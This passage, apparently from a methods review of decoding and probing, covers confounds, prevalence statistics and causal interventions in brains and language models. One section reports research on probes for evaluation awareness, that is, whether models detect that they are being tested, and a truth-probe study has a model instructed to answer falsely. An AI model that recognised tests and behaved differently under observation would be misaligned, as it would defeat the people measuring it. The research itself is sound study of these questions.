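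Suppose the true accuracy is 65% for six of 20 people and 50% for the other 14, and each person completes 100 test trials. The group average is about 54.5%, and the t-test typically gives a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02. A paper might then report that "the brain represents" the property, although it can't be decoded from 14 of the 20 people. Combining p-values across recordings with Fisher's method has a similar limitation. Meshulam and colleagues note that a few significant sessions can make a brain region significant even when its typical effect, after correction, is below zero.

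Their alternative to the t-test is prevalence inference, which estimates how common the effect is. In the version that Allefeld and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Friston and others, the researcher finds the lowest accuracy among $N$ participants and calculates $p$, the chance that a person without the information would score at least that high. If a share $\gamma$ of the population has the information, a randomly chosen person reaches this score with a probability of at most $(1-\gamma)p + \gamma$. The p-value for the hypothesis that the share is no larger than $\gamma_0$ is therefore

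$$\left[(1-\gamma_0)\,p + \gamma_0\right]^N.$$

For 12 participants and $p = 0.30$, testing $\gamma_0 = 0.5$ gives $0.65^{12} \approx 0.006$. The researcher can conclude that most people have the information, even though the weakest participant's result was far from significant. Allefeld and colleagues suggest calling an effect "typical" only if it passes this test at $\gamma_0 = 0.5$.

Even if every participant's result is perfect, the method can only show that more than 78% of the population has the effect when it tests 12 people, and it needs at least 29 people to show that more than 90% does. The result also depends on the lowest score, so one participant who slept through the session can ruin it. *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* instead tests each participant separately and estimates the prevalence from the results. If 14 of 20 people are significant at 0.05, a simple estimate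 that allows for false positives is $(0.70 - 0.05)/0.95$, or about 68%. This is the share of people who would show the effect in such an experiment. If the test often misses the information, the share of people who have it will be higher.

Group tests can be especially misleading for a set of properties. Suppose "living" is decodable in half the participants and "edible" only in the other half. Both group averages will be above chance, and a conjunction test on the two group results may be significant, although nobody's activity carries both properties. To claim that individuals represent the whole set, the researcher has to take the largest p-value within each person, then test how common it is across people for every property to be decodable. With four properties and 12 participants, $p$ in the prevalence formula becomes the largest of 48 p-values.

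## Checking what the decoder follows and whether the system uses it

Significant results for every property in a set show only that the decoders performed better than expected by chance. A decoder can pass this test even if it responds partly to a confound. Researchers can check for this by testing the trained decoder on stimuli in which only the confound varies. To find out whether the system itself uses the decoded information, they have to alter the activity or relate it to behaviour.

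### Measuring how far a score depends on a confound

Klein's readout $T + \alpha N$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, has a perfect AUROC for the target property but also responds to the confound. Three measures can reveal such a mixture:

- **Dependence with the target fixed.** This is the discriminant check from the noun study, averaged over the two values of $T$. It runs from 0 to 0.5.
- **Accuracy on conflict cases.** This is the AUROC for $T$ on only those stimuli where the confound points the wrong way, such as long living nouns and short nonliving ones.
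- **Sensitivity to edits.** The researcher changes only the confound and divides the average change in the score by the average gap between the two classes. A value of 0% means no net effect, and 100% means that editing the confound moves the score as far as changing the target property would.

For nouns, an edit might replace "hippo" with "hippopotamus", which lengthens the word without changing the animal. The next table shows the measures for the readout $T + \alpha N$ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The nouns are the original 400, in which "living" and "short" agree 80% of the time.

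| Share of length in the readout | AUROC for "living" | Dependence on length | AUROC on conflict cases | Sensitivity to edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ | 0.991 | 0 | 0.991 | 0% |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.992 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 50% |
| $\alpha = 0.8$ | 0.984 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 80% |

The ordinary AUROC is nearly the same for the three readouts. It rises slightly at $\alpha = 0.5$ because length corrects more of the ranking errors caused by noise than it introduces. Conflict cases reveal the mixture, but they can't be the only criterion, because a readout that used only the confound, in reverse, would rank all of them correctly.

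### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivity

Klein trained 70 standard probes in each of four settings on the activations of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes differed in depth, algorithm and tuning. The target and confound agreed in 90% of the training texts.

Crowd workers had already written the edits for the restaurant reviews, and a language model made the others. In product reviews, for example, it removed a negation by changing "doesn't work" to "fails". Klein kept only the edits that two language models both judged to have changed the confound and nothing else important. For the product reviews, Klein used a word list to check the change in the confound. The table gives the sensitivity of probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

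| Texts | Target property | Confound | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 54–83% | 25–63% |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42% | 11–33% |
| Product reviews | Negative sentiment | Negation | 3–12% | 2–11% |
| Product reviews | Negative sentiment | First person | 11–22% | 6–25% |

For some of the restaurant probes, rewriting only what a review says about the food moves the "service" score most of the way to the other class. Choosing the most accurate probe doesn't reliably prevent this, since the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ran from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting and model. As a check, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which typically moved scores by only 1 to 6%.

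The exact figures for restaurants depend on which edits are included. Both judges accepted only 86 of the 210 edits. Using all 210 raises the range for Qwen's near-best probes from 46–89% to 61–115%, although the probes stay in much the same order. The small effects of negation are also uncertain. Two other language models rated 12 to 22% of a sample of the accepted negation edits as faulty, mostly because the edit had changed the opinion or its strength.

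The two product-review settings separate the influence of the training sample from that of ordinary language. With the same 90% agreement in training, median sensitivity was 12 to 17% for the first person and 5 to 6% for negation, even though negation is more closely tied to sentiment in ordinary reviews. Negation occurs in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both. A confound that seems unrelated to the property can therefore matter more than an obvious one if the training sample happens to link it to the property.

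When Klein trained the probes on texts where target and confound were unrelated, the net effect of edits stayed within 8% in every setting except restaurants, where it reached up to 28% for Qwen's near-best probes. The remaining sensitivity seems to come from the model, because opinions of food and of service change its activations in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83. If a decoder scores texts along the direction $u$ that separates good service from bad, and better food adds $v$ to the activations, then better food changes the score by $u \cdot v$, which is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. Balanced training data cannot put them at right angles, but a classifier such as logistic regression can learn weights that avoid much of the overlap.

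Researchers can also choose the probe with the best AUROC on conflict cases instead of the best overall AUROC. This lowered Qwen's sensitivity from 69% to 54% for restaurants, from 22% to 13% for biographies and from 17% to 11% for the first person, and reduced AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. Klein then added probes that first erase the confound's direction within each class. Selecting by conflict cases always picked one of these, and sensitivity fell to 34%, 3% and 7%, with an average reduction in AUROC of at most 0.007. The method needs labels for the confound but no edits.

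Selecting probes by conflict cases can reduce accuracy by more than this. In another test, probes decoded whether online comments were toxic, and the confound was whether a comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. On conflict cases, the near-best probes had AUROCs below 0.5, so they tended to score harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. When the probes read only the last token, selecting by conflict cases reduced sensitivity to the confound from 67% to 9% but also lowered AUROC by 0.156, evidently because much of the original accuracy had come from the confound.

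### Thirty-six framings of one concept

All these measures require the researcher to name the confound. The wording that defines a property can determine what a decoder follows, but few researchers would think to name it as a confound. Noël (2026) tested this for evaluation awareness in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. Devbunova had already found that a probe for evaluation awareness could be tracking prompt format.

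A common method averages a model's activations on prompts that announce a test and subtracts the average on prompts that describe ordinary use. The model's score is how well the resulting direction separates new prompts of the two kinds. Researchers have compared these scores across models to find out whether larger models recognise tests better. But a test can be announced in many ways, so Noël wrote six framings for tests and six for ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same task text inside each.

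Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on which two framings were contrasted. It was positive for 21 pairs of framings and negative for 15. Contrasting a trial monitored by human supervisors with an agent partway through a job gave +0.94, while contrasting the same trial with a private chat gave −0.82. Two published studies disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with model size, and both their correlations lie within this range.

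With only four models, extreme correlations can arise by chance. Noël therefore split the 400 test prompts in half and estimated each framing pair's trend on each half. The two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.78, so they mostly reflect the framings rather than the particular test prompts. The sign of the correlation also depended on the framing among six Qwen3 models and among four OLMo-2 models, although most correlations were positive (67% for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2).

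Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Much more came from the interaction between model and framing, meaning that different framings put the models in different orders. Noël expresses the reliability of a comparison with $k$ framings and $n$ batches of test prompts as

$$\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \frac{1}{k}V_{\text{framing}} + \frac{1}{n}V_{\text{prompts}} + \frac{1}{kn}V_{\text{rest}}},$$

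where $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance between models, $V_{\text{framing}}$ and $V_{\text{prompts}}$ come from the interactions of model with framing and with test prompts, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variance. With one framing and one batch, the reliability is 0.018, where 0.80 is a conventional minimum. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. If models really differ as much as published scores suggest, about nine framings would be enough.

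The result undermines any comparison of models that relies on a single framing. But the 0.8% doesn't measure how well the models recognise tests. If all four recognised them equally well, differences between models would account for none of the variance, even with a perfect probe. Noël also designed the framings, so framings that researchers typically write might account for less of the variance.

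The directions also varied with the pair of framings used to build them. Two directions built from the same pair but with different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. The usual test prompts would not show which direction tracks evaluation, because a classifier given only which words each prompt contains can separate the prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. In one published study, directions built with shuffled labels reached 70 to 116% of the reported scores.

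A property set therefore needs several versions of each property as well as several properties. In the noun study, the researcher could present the nouns in five different sentences, or define "living" by contrasting animals with tools in one version and plants with buildings in another. Suppose the choice of version shifts the accuracy for "living" with a standard deviation of 5 points. Adding nouns to one version does not reduce this error, but averaging over nine versions reduces it to about 1.7 points. Training on some versions and testing on others would also show whether the decoder has found something the versions share. If the decoder succeeds on "edible" in only one version, the claim should be limited to that version.

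### What it takes to show use

Even when a decoder depends only on the target property, the system may not use that information. The randomly inserted property that Ivanova and colleagues describe is one example, because it could not have helped with the task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) examined whether a property that can be decoded accurately must be relevant to the task, and Klein cites the paper among work showing that it need not be. For instance, a network trained to judge sentiment may still encode whether a noun is plural because its word vectors already contained that information.

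The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activity represents a property, and turns each into a test:

| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| **Information:** the activity carries information about the property | A probe can decode the property |
| **Use:** the system uses this information for its task | Reducing the information makes the output worse |
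| **Misrepresentation:** the activity can be wrong about the property | Changing the activity so that probes read the correct value improves the output |

To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines a model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If changing the activations until probes classify the word as a noun also makes the model classify the sentence as grammatical, that supports this explanation. The result would then help explain a particular error, as well as show that the information affects the model's output.

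The tests for use and misrepresentation also require the intervention to leave every other property unchanged. Suppose a researcher erases information from a model's activations about whether the nouns in a sentence are singular or plural, and the model then chooses the wrong verb form. If the erasure also damaged information about the sentence's structure, that damage could explain the mistake. Harding would check for such damage with probes for the other properties. Ideally, the check would cover every way later layers might extract information from the activations. Since nobody knows all of these, Harding suggests training several probes for each property and treating representation as a matter of degree.

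### Removing information from a network

In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a model uses a property by locating the property's direction with a linear probe, removing that direction from the activations, and measuring how much worse the model performed. How well a property could be decoded did not reliably indicate how much the model needed it. Other experiments have found more evidence that models use decodable information. According to the review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), altering what BERT's activations encode about relative clauses suggested that BERT uses the clauses' boundaries when choosing between singular and plural verbs.

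Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, examined the interventions themselves. BERT had to fill in the verb in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target property was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and a second property was whether the noun just before the verb ("keys") is. Separate probes, trained on data in which the two properties were unrelated, measured two things after each intervention:

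- **Completeness** is how close the probe's output for the target comes to the intended result, from 0 to 1. The intended result is an even split if the researcher is removing the property, and the opposite value if the researcher is reversing it.
- **Selectivity** is how little the probe's output for the other property changes, where 1 means not at all.

The table gives each method's final-layer results at that method's most reliable setting. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two measures.

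| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes the property (linear) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property (linear) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Reverses the property (linear) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverses the property (nonlinear) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

For a removal method, a completeness of 0.33 means that the probe still favoured one answer with about 83% confidence on average. If behaviour survives such an intervention, the system may be using the information that remains. The low values may partly be a measurement problem, though. Every English subject is either singular or plural, so removing number produces activations unlike any that the probes saw in training. Reversing number has a natural counterpart, since "boy" could have been "boys".

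AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy on the verbs from 98.6% to almost zero, as expected if BERT uses the reversed information. But Canby and colleagues made this change in the last layer, at the position of the missing verb, where the activations may encode the form of the verb that BERT is about to produce rather than anything about the subject. In layers 1 to 9, the nonlinear methods were more reliable than AlterRep, and no method was reliable in every layer. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The method it introduces reversed the target property completely and was more reliable than the methods it was compared with in all but one set of tests.

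An unselective intervention can make it look as if the system uses the decoded property when it actually uses a confound. If a researcher trains the probe on the original 400 nouns, its direction will mix "living" with length, and removing that direction will remove some information about each. The system's answers may then change because they depended on the information about length.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the direction of a truth probe with the features it is made of. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. A probe separated true statements from false ones in its activations with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers also broke the activations down into 16,384 features using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe activity with few active features at a time. Then they removed different parts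 of the activations and counted how often the model's answer changed:

| Removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that are both aligned with the probe and estimated to affect the answer | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6–7% |
| 16 random features | About 1% |

The direction influences the answers, since random features had almost no effect. But the features that looked most important for the probe were not the most important for the model, even though removing them took away more of the activity than removing the features in the second row.

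It is less clear that the influence has to do with truth. In 800 statements, removing the 16 features in the second row changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues see this consistency as a sign of a causal effect. The imbalance is partly because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but a larger share of the "True" answers changed (12%) than of the "False" ones (4%). Removing features that encoded a tendency to answer "True" would also produce this pattern. The removal lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33% and did not make it more honest.

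### When changing the probe's direction has no effect

Researchers can also push the activations along a probe's direction, which they call steering. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found that a probe could read a condition from Gemma's activations, but that steering did not control the model's answers. The paper recommends requiring causal control for claims about how a model works. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure for carrying digits when adding numbers, but interprets it more cautiously because the researchers changed one token in one layer, and the model might spread the information over several tokens or layers.

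The more cautious reading seems right, partly because the best direction for reading a property is often not the direction along which the activity changes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains the difference for a standard linear classifier, whose weights are

$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma_W$ describes the variation within the classes. In Kriegeskorte and Douglas's two-voxel example, the best weights are $(1, -1)$, because the second voxel serves only to cancel the noise in the first. But the classes differ only along $(1, 0)$. Steering along the weights changes the second voxel, which says nothing about the signal.

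Removing the weight direction doesn't erase the property either. It replaces both voxels with their average, which still contains half the signal along with the noise. A researcher who saw no change in behaviour afterwards could wrongly conclude that the system doesn't use the signal. The linear erasure methods used to adjust for confounds take this into account.

Another approach measures how sensitive a model's performance is to small changes along a probe's directions. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) did this for 12 linguistic properties at 19 points during the training of two Pythia models. Decodability usually rose steadily, but for several properties sensitivity peaked and then declined. A property can therefore stay decodable while small changes to it affect next-word prediction less. However, sensitivity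 is only a rough guide to what a model uses. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing the 16 features with the highest estimated sensitivity changed only 5.4% of answers.

### Linking decoder scores to people's behaviour

Researchers cannot erase a direction from a volunteer's brain activity and test how the brain works without it. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, therefore looked for a statistical link between classifier scores and reaction times. If the brain makes decisions from the same information as the classifier, people should respond faster to pictures with scores far from the classifier's boundary, because those pictures should be easy to categorise.

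The researchers used two existing fMRI datasets, each from 15 people who had viewed pictures while doing an unrelated task. For each categorisation task, 50 other people sorted the same pictures online as quickly as they could. Because the people in the scanner weren't categorising anything, differences in their reaction times could not have produced the decoding. The researchers also calculated the correlations separately for animate and inanimate pictures, so that a general difference in speed between the two classes couldn't produce a correlation.

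| | Voxels where the category was decodable | Voxels where scores predicted reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first dataset | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate pictures, none for inanimate |
| Animate or inanimate, second dataset | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate pictures, none for inanimate |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | None |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, none for bodies |

Animacy was decodable from early visual areas onward, but the link to reaction times was strongest in later areas of the ventral visual pathway. This fits the idea that only some of the decodable information is in a form suited to the decision. The lack of a link for inanimate pictures is harder to explain. People may look for evidence of an animal and answer "inanimate" when they find none, in which case distance from the boundary would not affect reaction times for inanimate pictures.

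As with removal, finding no link doesn't show that the information is irrelevant. The method assumes that the brain uses something like a linear boundary and that greater distance from that boundary means a faster answer. The information might also matter for a different task.

A confound can also link decoder scores to how easily people recognise objects. Larger or more colourful objects may be easier to recognise and also produce scores further from the boundary. Grootswagers and colleagues regard this partly as a strength, because if people use colour to recognise animals, the analysis should find the areas that register colour. It is still a problem for claims about animacy, and they advise controlling such features in the stimuli.

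### When the system uses the confound

We can show that a system uses the information a decoder found without knowing what that information is. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) provides a realistic example. Ten language models judged whether arguments were logically valid. The plausibility of the content influenced the judgements of all ten when they answered directly, but the influence was weaker when they reasoned step by step first.

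Suppose a researcher trains a probe for validity on arguments in which validity and plausibility agree 90% of the time. The probe may mostly detect plausibility. If so, removing the probe's direction will change the model's judgements of validity, because the model relies on plausibility to make them. Even with successful decoding and a successful removal experiment, the researcher could be wrong to conclude that the model represents validity. The next table compares two extreme cases.

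| | Model uses only validity | Model uses only plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| "Valid" is decodable when the two usually agree | Yes | Yes |
| Removing the decoder's direction changes the model's answers | Yes | Yes |
| Changing only the plausibility of an argument changes the answers | No | Yes |
| The model is right about valid arguments with implausible conclusions | Usually | Rarely |

The tests in the last two rows don't require access to the activations. They apply Klein's edits and conflict cases to the system's own answers instead of the decoder's score. Real models may use both properties, and some in this study were right on 80 to 91% of the arguments when answering directly. If a model does use both, the researcher has to train a separate probe for each property on balanced arguments, remove one property at a time, and use further probes to check that the other is intact.

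A property set makes the removal test more specific. In the noun study, the researcher could ask a language model four questions about each noun, remove one property at a time, and see which answers become less accurate. Removing "edible" should mainly affect answers about whether things are edible. If removing any one property affects all four kinds of answer equally, the intervention is probably unselective, or the four decoders share a direction that may come from a confound. The researcher can also remove length. If only the answers about whether things are alive get worse, the model has been using length to answer that question, which successfully decoding "edible" or "larger than a shoebox" would not have revealed.
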